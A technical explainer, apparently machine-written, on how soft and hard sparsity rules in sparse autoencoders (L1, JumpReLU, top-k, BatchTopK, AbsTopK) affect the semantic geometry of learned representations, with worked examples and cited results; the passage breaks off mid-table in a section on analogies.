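# Soft and hard sparsity in learned representations, and what each does to semantic structure

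## What soft and hard sparsity are, and how semantic structure is measured

A neural network's representation of an input is sparse when only a few of its numbers are nonzero. Researchers impose sparsity mostly to make representations easier to interpret. When only three units out of thousands are active on a sentence, a person may be able to say what each one stands for. Soft sparsity comes from penalizing activity during training, which lets the number of active units vary from input to input. Hard sparsity comes from a selection rule that fixes or caps that number. Both discard much of the original representation, which may include part of its semantic geometry, meaning the way distances and directions between representations reflect relations of meaning. For example, *cat* lies nearer to *dog* than to *carburettor*.

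### Why single units are hard to name

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that each layer of the network updates in turn. Image models do much the same. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) analysed a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and gathers information from all of them into one summary vector. The vectors are long. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 768 numbers per image and 1,536 per sentence. Each number is the value of one unit, and in a dense vector nearly every unit has a nonzero value on every input.

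Reading such a vector unit by unit mostly does not work, because a typical unit responds strongly to several things that people would consider unrelated. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both tigers and cars. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic, while a monosemantic unit responds to one concept that a person would recognise.

The usual explanation is superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but very many more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore store more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction spread across many units, so that each unit takes part in many features. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cautions that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. It cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in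 which polysemantic units appeared even though there were enough units for each feature to have its own. Another reason is that the axes of the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output, have no special standing. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get the same computation, so nothing ties a concept to an axis.

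Sparsity looked like a way out because any one token involves few of the concepts that a model has learned. Suppose that the dense vector $x$ is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large stock. Then one can look for the stock, a matrix $D$ with one direction per column, together with a short list of coefficients $z$ such that

$$x \approx Dz, \qquad \|z\|_0 \text{ small},$$

where $\|z\|_0$, or L0, is the number of entries of $z$ that are not zero. The idea is much older than language models. Olshausen and Field applied it to natural images in the 1990s and found that the learned pieces resembled what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. It does rest on two assumptions, that concepts are directions which add up and that few of them are present at a time. Barez and colleagues list a fair number of counterexamples to the first. As for the second, a method that enforces sparsity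 will return a sparse code whether or not the concepts underneath are sparse, so the sparseness of the result is no evidence for it.

### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding $D$ and $z$ is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild another model's activations from a sparse code. Older methods solved a fresh optimisation problem for every input, which is hopeless at the scale of a modern language model; an SAE learns an encoder that produces the code in one step. The encoder gives each of its $m$ units a score and passes the scores through an activation function $\sigma$, which settles what becomes of each one:

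$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(a).$$

The decoder adds up the directions of the active units, each weighted by its value:

$$\hat{x} = Dz + b = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i.$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a learned matrix, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets, and the columns $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of $D$ are the dictionary, one direction per unit. The dictionary usually has far more directions than $x$ has numbers. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, went as far as 16 million units, trained on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. Training minimises

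$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error, $S$ is a charge for activity and $\lambda$ sets the price. The difference between soft and hard sparsity lies entirely in the choice of $\sigma$ and $S$.

The oldest choice for language models takes $\sigma$ to be the ReLU function, which turns negative scores into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and uses the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values, $S(z) = \|z\|_1 = \sum_i |z_i|$. Penalizing L0 would be more natural, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. L1 has a usable slope, but it also has side effects. One is that training can lower the penalty without making the code sparser, by scaling the code down and the dictionary up. Researchers prevent this by holding every $d_i$ at length one.

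The other side effect is harder to remove, because L1 penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence. Suppose a unit's ideal value on some input is 3 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss $(3 - z)^2 + z$ is lowest at $z = 2.5$. If the ideal value is 0.4, the loss is lowest at $z = 0$. So the penalty that removes weak activations also reduces strong ones by $\lambda/2$, which most of the literature calls shrinkage. Gao and colleagues checked for it by freezing the dictionary and the choice of active units and refitting only the values. In SAEs trained with L1, the refitted values were higher on average.

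**Thresholds.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separate the decision whether a unit is active from the estimate of how active it is. Their function, JumpReLU, has a learned threshold $\theta_i$ for each unit:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the threshold with a unit whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but not reliably negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the small false positives through. Lowering the unit's offset until they disappear also lowers every genuine activation, whereas a threshold removes the false positives without changing the activations above it. They penalize L0, which gives the threshold no gradient, so they substitute an artificial slope in a narrow window around $\theta_i$.

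**Top-k.** The hard rule drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest scores on each input:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} a_i & \text{if } a_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest of } a_1, \dots, a_m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the training loss is the reconstruction error alone, apart from a small auxiliary term that many implementations add to keep units in use. Strictly, $k$ is a ceiling, because implementations also set any negative survivor to zero, though Gao and colleagues report that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive. Typical values are small beside the dictionary; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the common range.

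Top-k also makes each unit's activity depend on the other units' scores. A unit can have a high score and still be inactive because $k$ other units scored higher. Zhang and colleagues call this relative activation, in contrast to the absolute activation of a ReLU unit, which is on or off regardless of the other units. This competition between units can also reorder an input's nearest neighbours.

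**BatchTopK.** In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) objected that a fixed count of active units treats every input as equally complicated. Their rule pools the scores from a batch of $B$ inputs and keeps the largest $Bk$, regardless of which inputs they come from. The implementation in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) flattens the batch into one list of length $Bm$ and keeps the $kB$ largest entries. The average is then exactly $k$ active units per input, but the count varies between inputs, from one to more than 80 in Bussmann and colleagues' own SAE. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference from Top-k in terms of constrained optimisation. Top-k in effect sets a separate penalty on activity for each input, at whatever level gives that input $k$ active units, whereas BatchTopK sets a single penalty for the whole batch.

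Pooling is awkward after training because an input's code should not depend on the rest of its batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore record the smallest surviving value in each of a number of training batches and use the average as a fixed global threshold. After training, a BatchTopK autoencoder is thus a threshold autoencoder, and its average number of active units per input stays close to $k$ only to the extent that new data resemble the training data.

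**Dead units.** Both approaches can leave some units permanently unused. A dead unit is one that is never active on any input tested. In practice this requires a cut-off, and Gao and colleagues count a unit as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Up to 90% of their units died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with them. The main countermeasure is the auxiliary term, which trains dead units to reconstruct what the live ones missed. A dead unit does not affect distances between codes, because a coordinate that is always zero adds nothing to them. But its direction remains in $D$, so anyone measuring the dictionary's geometry has to decide whether to exclude it.

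### Two meanings of "soft" and "hard"

A made-up example with five units and two inputs shows how the rules differ. Input A has many strong scores and input B has one. The L1 row assumes that the five directions are perpendicular and that training has found the exact minimum.

| Rule | A: scores 5, 4, 3, 1, 0.5 | B: scores 2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Number active | Surviving values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
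| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 4 and 3, free to vary | shrunk |
| Threshold at 0.7 | 5, 4, 3, 1, 0 | 2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 and 2, free to vary | kept |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 5, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 and 2, fixed | kept |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | 5, 4, 3, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1, average fixed | kept |

The last two columns are separate properties, and writers use "soft" and "hard" for both. In signal processing, soft thresholding subtracts a constant from the values that survive, while hard thresholding leaves them unchanged. By that usage, only the L1 row is soft. Writers on SAEs more often use the words to describe the count. For Oh and colleagues, soft sparsity is a penalty that guarantees nothing about any single input, and hard sparsity is top-k. The survey by Barez and colleagues calls L1 "soft" and both top-k rules "hard", and labels thresholds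 "learned".

The count of active units is the better basis for the definitions, because the phrase "a fixed number of active units" refers to it. On that basis, L1 and JumpReLU are both soft, top-k is hard, and BatchTopK is hard only on average. JumpReLU can be confusing because it switches units off as abruptly as top-k does and shrinks nothing, yet its count can vary. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise calls JumpReLU's selection discrete but not "hard-k". In its experiments with noise added to the scores, JumpReLU's L0 fell as low as 122 against a target of 256, while the two top-k rules held theirs by construction.

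This matters for any claim that hard sparsity beats soft sparsity, or the reverse. A comparison of top-k with an L1 penalty changes both columns of the table at once, so a difference in outcome may come from the fixed count or from the absence of shrinkage. A comparison of top-k with JumpReLU changes only the count, or comes much closer to doing so. Shrinkage is not innocent as far as geometry goes, either. In the L1 row the largest and the fourth value of input A go from a ratio of 5:1 to one of 9:1, which turns the code in a new direction as well as shortening it. (Oh and colleagues use "shrinkage" for something else again, a scatter of weak activations over many units.)

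### Three places to look for structure

Once an SAE has processed a set of inputs there are three collections of vectors whose geometry one can measure. The codes $z$ have one vector per input and $m$ coordinates. The reconstructions $\hat{x}$ also have one vector per input, but in the space of the original dense vectors. The dictionary has one vector per unit, $d_i$, and no inputs in it at all. (When someone applies top-k directly to a dense vector, with no autoencoder, there is no dictionary, and the truncated vector serves as both code and approximation.)

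The first two are related by a short formula. Leaving out the offset $b$, the inner product of two reconstructions is

$$(Dz)^\top (Dz') = z^\top (D^\top D)\, z',$$

whereas the inner product of the two codes is $z^\top z'$. These agree for all codes only if $D^\top D$ is the identity matrix, meaning that all dictionary directions are perpendicular and of length one. With more units than dimensions that is impossible.

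Suppose that an SAE has one unit for *sofa* and another for *couch*, that the two units' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and that each word activates only its own unit. The two codes then share no active units, so their cosine similarity is zero, as it would be for *sofa* and *volcano*. The two reconstructions still have a similarity of 0.95. Someone who searched for neighbours only among the codes would therefore conclude that sparsity had destroyed the relation between the words, even though the reconstructions preserve it.

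Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in a footnote. With unlimited units and $k = 1$, an SAE could devote a unit to every possible input and reconstruct everything perfectly, but its code would have no structure. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) argue more generally in *Binary Sparse Codes* that a code can hold enough information to reconstruct an input precisely and still fail to put similar inputs near each other. So we can infer little about a code's geometry from low reconstruction error, the number that SAE papers most often report.

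Reconstructions can also get worse while a measure of semantic structure stays the same. Halving every value in every code leaves all cosine similarities between codes unchanged but makes every reconstruction too short. Similarly, lowering $k$ after freezing a trained dictionary cannot change the dictionary's geometry, because its directions are fixed, however much the codes and reconstructions degrade.

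### Measuring whole representations

The simplest check is neighbour overlap, the share of an item's nearest neighbours that are still among its nearest after the representation changes. If seven of the ten words closest to *cat* in the dense space are still among its ten closest in the sparse code, the overlap for *cat* is 0.7.

Neighbour overlap treats the original neighbours as correct, and they may not be. Ramos and colleagues worked with images of handwritten digits, where pixel distance is a poor guide to similarity, so they preferred kNN accuracy, which measures the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have the same label. (This k is the number of neighbours, not the k of top-k.) If 27 of the 30 images nearest to a handwritten four are also fours, that image scores 0.9. The two measurements can disagree. If a code replaces a four's mismatched neighbours with other fours, neighbour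 overlap falls and kNN accuracy rises. A code that jumbles all the fours among themselves keeps its kNN accuracy but loses whatever distinctions the dense space made within the class.

Structure preservation measures similarities beyond the immediate neighbourhood. It is the Spearman correlation between the similarities of all pairs of items (or a large sample of pairs) before and after sparsification, which compares only their rank order. Suppose the dense similarities are 0.8 for *cat–dog*, 0.3 for *dog–car* and 0.2 for *cat–car*. If the sparse ones are 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1, because the order is unchanged even though every number has fallen. If the last two pairs swap ranks, the score drops to 0.5. Like neighbour overlap, this measure takes the original space as the standard and depends on the choice of similarity. Ramos and colleagues computed it with both Euclidean distance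 and cosine similarity, because only the first depends on vector length, and some of their methods did better on one than on the other.

A clustering score measures how well items fall into the groups they should. In the common version, an algorithm groups the vectors without using any labels, and the score compares those groups with the labels. If the algorithm splits 100 news articles into two groups, and 90 of the articles carry the majority label of their group, a score called purity is 0.9. For codes with a fixed number $k$ of active units, Ramos and colleagues use a more direct measure. They take the average number of active units that two items of the same class share, subtract the average for two items of different classes, and divide by $k$. Their codes had 16 active units out of 1,024. If two fours shared nine active units on average, and a four shared three with other digits, the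 score for fours would be (9 − 3)/16, or 0.375. They also use a stricter version that compares each class only with the class most similar to it, since an average over all other digits can hide the fact that fours and nines look almost the same.

The analogy test depends on direction, whereas the measures above all depend on how near items are to one another. In the standard example, evaluators take the vector for *king*, subtract *man*, add *woman*, and check whether the word nearest to the result is *queen*. They usually exclude the three question words as answers, which makes the test easier. The test succeeds reliably only if the step from *man* to *woman* is roughly parallel to the step from *king* to *queen*, and a representation can place similar words near each other without having that property.

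### Measuring single units

Unlike the other measures, the word intrusion test looks at one unit at a time and needs people to judge it. The experimenter lists the words that activate a unit most, adds one that does not strongly activate it, shuffles them, and asks people to find the odd one out. Given *violin, oboe, mortgage, cello, flute*, nearly everybody will pick *mortgage*, and the unit passes. If the unit's top words are *violin, Tuesday, gravel, tax* and *oboe*, people see no common theme and pick the intruder about as often as they would by guessing.

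The test covers only the top of a unit's range. A unit whose top five words fit together perfectly may respond to many unrelated things at lower values, and the test would not detect this. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem in automated scoring. A unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop" earned a high score for the explanation "stop", which is far too broad.

Results about single units can't stand in for results about whole representations, or vice versa. Rotating a set of word vectors leaves every distance and angle between them unchanged, so neighbour overlap and structure preservation are perfect and the analogy test gives the same answers. But after an arbitrary rotation, each unit is a mixture of several old ones, so if the old units passed the word intrusion test, the new ones very likely fail it. The reverse can happen with a code that assigns each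 word to one of a thousand coherent topics and activates only that topic's unit, always at the same value. The units could all pass the intrusion test, but words within a topic become identical and all topics are equally far apart, so the topic of musical instruments is no nearer to orchestras than to mortgages.

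## What keeping only the k largest activations does to distances and directions

Top-k can change an item's nearest neighbour, and vectors of four numbers are enough to show how. Take three items with these values on four units:

$$x = (1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.1), \quad y = (1, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1), \quad w = (1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8).$$

The same three units are strong in $x$ and $y$, which differ only in that the values 0.9 and 0.8 are swapped. In $w$ the fourth unit is strong and the third is weak, the opposite of $x$. By cosine similarity, $y$ is clearly closer to $x$ than $w$ is. The table shows how several selection rules affect this comparison.

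| Rule | x becomes | y becomes | w becomes | cos(x, y) | cos(x, w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0.8 | 0.996 | 0.74 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Threshold at 0.85 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0.9, 0 | 1, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Soft thresholding at 0.85 | 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.15, 0, 0.05, 0 | 0.15, 0.05, 0, 0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
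| Soft thresholding at 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.5, 0.4, 0, 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Every rule that leaves two units active makes $w$ the nearest neighbour, and every rule that leaves three keeps $y$ nearest, so the number of active units causes the swap. Its sharpness depends on how the rule changes the surviving values. Soft thresholding cuts the second-largest value from 0.9 to 0.05, so it hardly matters that $x$ and $y$ have different second-largest units. Top-2 leaves that value at 0.9, and the mismatch nearly halves their similarity. A plain threshold at 0.85 produces exactly the same codes as top-2 without fixing the count, so the extra damage here comes from keeping the surviving values at full size, not from fixing the count.

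The example is rigged, of course. It has a near-tie exactly where the cut falls, and $k$ is tiny. If two codes have $k$ equally strong active units and differ in one of them, their cosine similarity is $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for $k = 2$ but 0.97 for $k = 32$. (Methods that expand a vector at random into many more units before applying top-k rely on this averaging.)

### Small changes and sudden jumps

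In the original space $x$ and $y$ are 0.14 apart. After top-2 they are 1.27 apart, nine times as far. Soft thresholding at 0.85 brings them down to 0.07 instead, and it can't do otherwise than shrink or preserve a distance. Its graph has slope zero where it removes a value and slope one where it keeps one, so two values that differ by some amount never differ by more afterwards. Adding up the squares over all units gives

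$$\|S_\tau(a) - S_\tau(b)\| \le \|a - b\|$$

for any two vectors of scores $a$ and $b$, where $S_\tau$ is soft thresholding at $\tau$. ReLU has the same property.

The guarantee covers only the scores, and the encoder matrix that computes them may already have stretched the distances. It also sets no lower limit on the resulting distance, and $x$ and $w$ start 0.99 apart but end up identical. It does not cover angles either. Soft thresholding at 0.85 turns (0.86, 0.84) and (0.84, 0.86) into (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). This halves the distance between them, but two vectors that pointed almost the same way are now perpendicular. The inequality therefore would not protect a search by cosine similarity.

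Top-k has no such inequality at all. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, put it in place of ReLU in image classifiers because they wanted it to jump. An attacker who looks for a tiny harmful change to a picture usually follows the gradient, and a function full of jumps gives no useful gradient. The jump happens when the $k$-th and the next score are equal. Call their common value $t$ and the two units $i$ and $j$. An arbitrarily small change can deactivate $i$ and activate $j$. The code then moves by $t\sqrt{2}$ and, in an SAE, the reconstruction moves by

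$$t\,\|d_i - d_j\|.$$

A smaller $k$ makes the jump larger, as Xiao and colleagues point out, because the $k$-th largest score is then higher. The formula also shows why the code can move further than the reconstruction. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ have a cosine similarity of 0.95, like the *sofa* and *couch* units described earlier, the code moves by $1.41t$ but the reconstruction moves by only $0.32t$.

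Xiao and colleagues also proved that such changes are common in wide layers. For a layer with random weights and no offsets, multiplying the input by a positive number doesn't change which units are active, but turning the input in a new direction almost certainly does once the layer is wide enough. Wider layers need smaller turns. The theorem doesn't imply that a small turn would change much of the active set in a trained SAE with a million units, because it counts any change, even one unit out of a hundred, and trained encoders are not random.

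The jumps come from keeping the surviving scores unchanged, not from fixing the count. A threshold that does this also causes jumps, because a unit's value goes from zero to $\theta$ as its score passes $\theta$. Subtracting the next largest score from each of the $k$ largest removes the jumps, because a unit's value shrinks to zero as it drops out. This rule still leaves at most $k$ units active. On the opening example with $k = 2$, it gives similarities of 0.80 and 1.00, which are still in the wrong order.

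Other methods compromise between hard and soft selection. *Continuous Relaxation of Discontinuous Shrinkage Operator* (2024) starts from hard thresholding and derives firm shrinkage, which sets small values to zero, leaves large ones unchanged and connects the two with a steep slope. As the upper threshold goes to infinity, this becomes soft thresholding. Firm shrinkage can stretch distances, but only by a bounded factor. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (2020) smooths top-k itself. The result stays close to hard top-k when there is a wide gap between the $k$-th score and the next, which is when hard top-k is already stable. *Fast LapSum* (2026) gives each unit a probability of being selected, but where a task needs exactly $k$ active units, it computes the code with ordinary top-k and uses the smooth version only for the gradient. That may help training, but the codes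 still jump. How much the jumps matter in practice depends on how often the scores of dissimilar units nearly tie at the cutoff.

### Variation spread over many directions

Near-ties affect individual pairs of items. Sparsity can also weaken a whole category of information, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue. Their concern is with units that researchers have labelled "reasoning" units because they are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Such text has recurring words, such as *wait*, and also a great deal of variation in phrasing and in how the writer divides the problem into steps. Ma and colleagues model an activation on such text as one fixed cue plus random variation:

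$$h = a\,v_0 + b\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i v_i .$$

The directions $v_0, \dots, v_n$ are perpendicular and have length one, $a$ and $b$ set the strength of the two parts, and the $\xi_i$ are independent Gaussian variables with variance $1/n$. The variation has an expected squared length of $b^2$ however large $n$ is, but each of its $n$ directions contributes only $b^2/n$ on average. The model's dictionary has one unit for each direction, so the code would reproduce $h$ exactly without sparsity, and any loss comes from sparsity alone.

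Under an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the cue loses the usual $\lambda/2$ and otherwise survives. Each coordinate of the variation has a typical size of $b/\sqrt{n}$, which falls below $\lambda/2$ as $n$ grows, so most of these coordinates drop to zero. Ma and colleagues show that the expected squared length left in the variation is at most

$$b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}.$$

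This bound falls exponentially in $n$. When $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an exact calculation gives the share of the variation's squared length that remains as 15% for $n = 100$, 1.2% for $n = 400$ and 0.04% for $n = 900$. The cue's value stays at 0.9 in all three cases.

For top-k, choosing by magnitude, they prove that the expected share of the variation that survives is at most

$$\frac{k}{n}\bigl(2\ln(2n) + 2\bigr).$$

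With $k$ fixed, the share of squared length that top-k keeps also goes to zero as $n$ grows, and keeping that share constant requires $k$ to grow almost in proportion to $n$. But the loss is much smaller than under L1, because top-k keeps the largest coordinates. Among many independent Gaussian coordinates, the largest tenth holds about 44% of the squared length and the largest hundredth about 8%.

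Most of the exponential loss comes from shrinkage. In the case with $n = 400$, the L1 code has about 18 of the 400 variation units active and keeps 1.2% of the squared length, while top-k with the same 18 units keeps about 26%. Two inputs that share the cue but vary independently therefore become more similar. Their cosine similarity is about 0.5 in the original space, about 0.79 after top-k, and about 0.99 after L1. Both rules weaken the distinctions among items that share a cue, but at an equal number of active units the L1 penalty weakens them far more.

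The analysis depends heavily on the assumption that the variation is the same in every direction. If paraphrases of an argument fall into a few clusters, an SAE can give each cluster its own unit, and a few active units will then capture much of the variation. The analysis also assumes that the dictionary's directions are perpendicular, which isn't true of real dictionaries, and it covers the choice of a code for a given dictionary but leaves out how training shapes the dictionary. Ma and colleagues call the model simplified and use it to motivate experiments. They also distinguish the loss it describes from feature absorption, where a specific unit takes over part of a general unit's role. In their model, units don't compete, and the loss comes only from the number of directions.

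Ma and colleagues took the 100 units that best separated reasoning text from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each unit into text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the units in a combination became more active, counting even small effects. For 248 of the remaining units, a language model wrote counterexamples, both non-reasoning text that activated the unit and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning unit. The results are consistent with the idea that sparse codes favour cues, but they don't show that sparsity is responsible, since a unit may follow wording simply because the model's own activations do. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be distributed over many units that look unremarkable individually.

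### Which shapes of data suit which rule

The Gaussian model has one cue and a featureless cloud around it. Concepts in a real network presumably have a variety of shapes, and Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, worked out which shapes each encoder can isolate. In their account, the activation function replaces the vector of scores $v$ with the nearest point of some permitted set $\mathcal{S}$:

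$$\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - v\|^2 .$$

For ReLU, the permitted set is all vectors with no negative entries. For top-k, the vectors must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. JumpReLU uses two projections, one like ReLU's and one onto vectors of zeros and ones that determines which units are on.

Convexity explains why ReLU is continuous but top-k is not. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, and projecting onto such a set never increases distances. ReLU projects onto the set of vectors with no negative entries, which is convex. The set for top-k, vectors with at most $k$ nonzero entries, is not convex because the midpoint between two of them can have as many as $2k$ nonzero entries.

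The permitted set also determines where in the input space a unit is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond exclusively to one concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. A top-k unit is active when its activation is among the k largest, which depends more on the input's direction than its length as long as offsets are small. Its region is one or more wedges, so top-k suits concepts that differ in angle. But top-k also uses the same number of units for every input, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions. Zhang and colleagues add that combining several ReLU units does not entirely remove their limitation. The region where a chosen set of ReLU units are all active is always convex, so no such set can isolate a concept that surrounds another.

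Hindupur and colleagues first tested these predictions on artificial clusters in two dimensions. Some were far from the origin and easy to separate with a straight line, while others were near the origin and surrounded by other clusters. They scored each unit by F1, which is high only if the unit is active on most of a cluster's points and on few others; 1 is perfect. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never above 0.5 on one that it couldn't. Top-k units were mediocre on both kinds, although they were predicted to have an advantage on the second.

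They also compared the full codes. With ReLU and JumpReLU, the codes for three of the clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm merged them. Top-k did slightly better, confusing clusters only in pairs. This is modest evidence that hard selection preserves geometry better, in a setting built to make flat boundaries fail.

To test the other prediction, they made five clusters in a 128-dimensional space and measured how well each SAE reconstructed them. The clusters had similar total variance but spanned 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The top-k SAE necessarily used the same number of units for every cluster, and it explained 80% of a cluster's variance only once $k$ exceeded that cluster's dimension. The six-dimensional cluster required $k = 8$. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more units for the higher-dimensional clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance for nearly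 all of them.

But the fixed cap can't be the whole reason. By the Gaussian calculation, about the largest third of a cluster's coordinates holds 80% of its variance. A dictionary with a pair of opposite units on each axis of a cluster could therefore have reached 80% with $k$ at about a third of the dimension. The trained SAE needed a $k$ three times as large, presumably because it had too few units for such a dictionary or because training didn't find one.

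The contrasts were milder on activations from trained networks. In a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, the $k$ that top-k needed for good reconstruction varied by part of speech, as the account predicts. In the vision model DINOv2, run on photographs from ten classes, all the rules produced codes that separated the classes. The codes differed in their single units, many of which were active together across unrelated classes.

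Hindupur and colleagues also built an encoder, SpaDE, to satisfy both requirements. It measures the distance from the input to a set of learned prototypes and projects the result onto the vectors whose entries are non-negative and add up to one. Because the sum is fixed, one unit's activation can rise only if others fall, but the number of active units varies with the input. SpaDE had a perfect F1 score on both kinds of two-dimensional cluster, although it split one cluster in two, and it had the best scores on the photographs. All the tests used mutually exclusive concepts, so they don't show how any of the encoders would handle an input that belongs to several concepts at once, which is the normal case in language. The same researchers' summary, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), overstates these results when it says that a unit will never activate for a concept of the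 wrong shape. In the experiments, the units did activate for such concepts, but they also activated for too many other things.

### Opposite meanings and negative values

ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k all permit only non-negative values. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, trace this restriction to the penalties from which one can derive the rules. They begin with the older problem of finding the best code for a given dictionary, which means minimising

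$$\tfrac12\|x - Dz - b\|^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ is the charge for activity. A standard algorithm alternates between a step that reduces the first term and a correction for the second. Starting from $z = 0$, the first step gives the scores $u = D^\top(x - b)$. The correction then replaces $u$ with the $z$ that minimises $\tfrac12\|z - u\|^2 + \lambda R(z)$. An SAE encoder amounts to a single round of this, with a learned matrix in place of $D^\top$. The choice of charge determines the rule:

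| Charge, for codes without negative values | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| L1: the sum of the values | subtract λ from each score, set negative results to zero |
| L0: the number of active units | keep scores of at least √(2λ) unchanged, set the rest to zero |
| Nothing for up to k active units, infinite above that | top-k |

The second row is easy to check. Keeping a score $u$ costs $\lambda$ and dropping it costs $u^2/2$, so the two break even at $u = \sqrt{2\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the threshold is 1. The third row is the projection that Hindupur and colleagues describe. (L1 subtracts all of $\lambda$ here, and not half of it, because of the factor ½ in front of the error.)

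One round is enough only when the dictionary directions are perpendicular. If the input is exactly the *sofa* direction, the *sofa* and *couch* units score 1 and 0.95, and plain top-2 would use both places for one meaning. More rounds would correct this, and a learned encoder may partly do so. Where it doesn't, near-duplicate units displace units for other attributes of the input, and a fixed count makes this worse.

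Zhu and colleagues object to the condition they had to attach to every row, that the code contains no negative values. Suppose a model stores gender on one axis, with male and female at opposite ends. A non-negative code needs two units with opposite directions, one for each end. In that code *male* is (1, 0) and *female* is (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0, the same as for two unrelated concepts. Two non-negative codes can never have a similarity below zero, so their similarity can't be used to distinguish opposite concepts from unrelated ones. The similarity of the reconstructions still can, because the two directions have a similarity of −1 there.

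Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. In their main illustration, a single unit is positive on *man* and negative on *woman* in otherwise identical sentences. They trained SAEs on two layers each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, setting $k$ to roughly a tenth of the dimension of each model's vectors (51 to 256). AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than top-k and JumpReLU at most levels of sparsity.

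Zhu and colleagues also ran six benchmark tasks on each of the eight layers. AbsTopK won 40 of the 48 comparisons, tied one and lost seven, although they describe it as better across the whole suite. Their table gives single scores, without the spread between training runs. The advantage is most consistent where the theory leads us to expect it. One task tests whether removing a few units can break the link between gender and profession in a biased classifier, and AbsTopK won it on all eight layers, for example with 0.35 against 0.26 for top-k on Qwen3-4B. On another task, which measures how well a few units predict a label, it lost on two of the eight.

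A further test added the learned directions to the activations of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B to make the models safer against harmful requests. AbsTopK scored higher than the other two SAEs on safety and general knowledge, and within one percentage point of a direction computed from labelled examples.

None of this measures distances between codes, and signed values can also distort the geometry. Training does not force the two ends of a unit to have opposite meanings. If an AbsTopK SAE puts *violin* at the positive end and *mortgage* at the negative end because the two never occur together, the codes will represent unrelated things as opposites. One persuasive example of a gender unit does not show how often the two ends are real opposites and how often they are unrelated.

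### Analogies and the number of attributes

The king and queen analogy, which Zhu and colleagues use to motivate signed values, in fact works perfectly well without them. Suppose that a code has four units, that each word has two attributes, and that $k = 2$:

| Word | male | female | human | royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| man | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| woman | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
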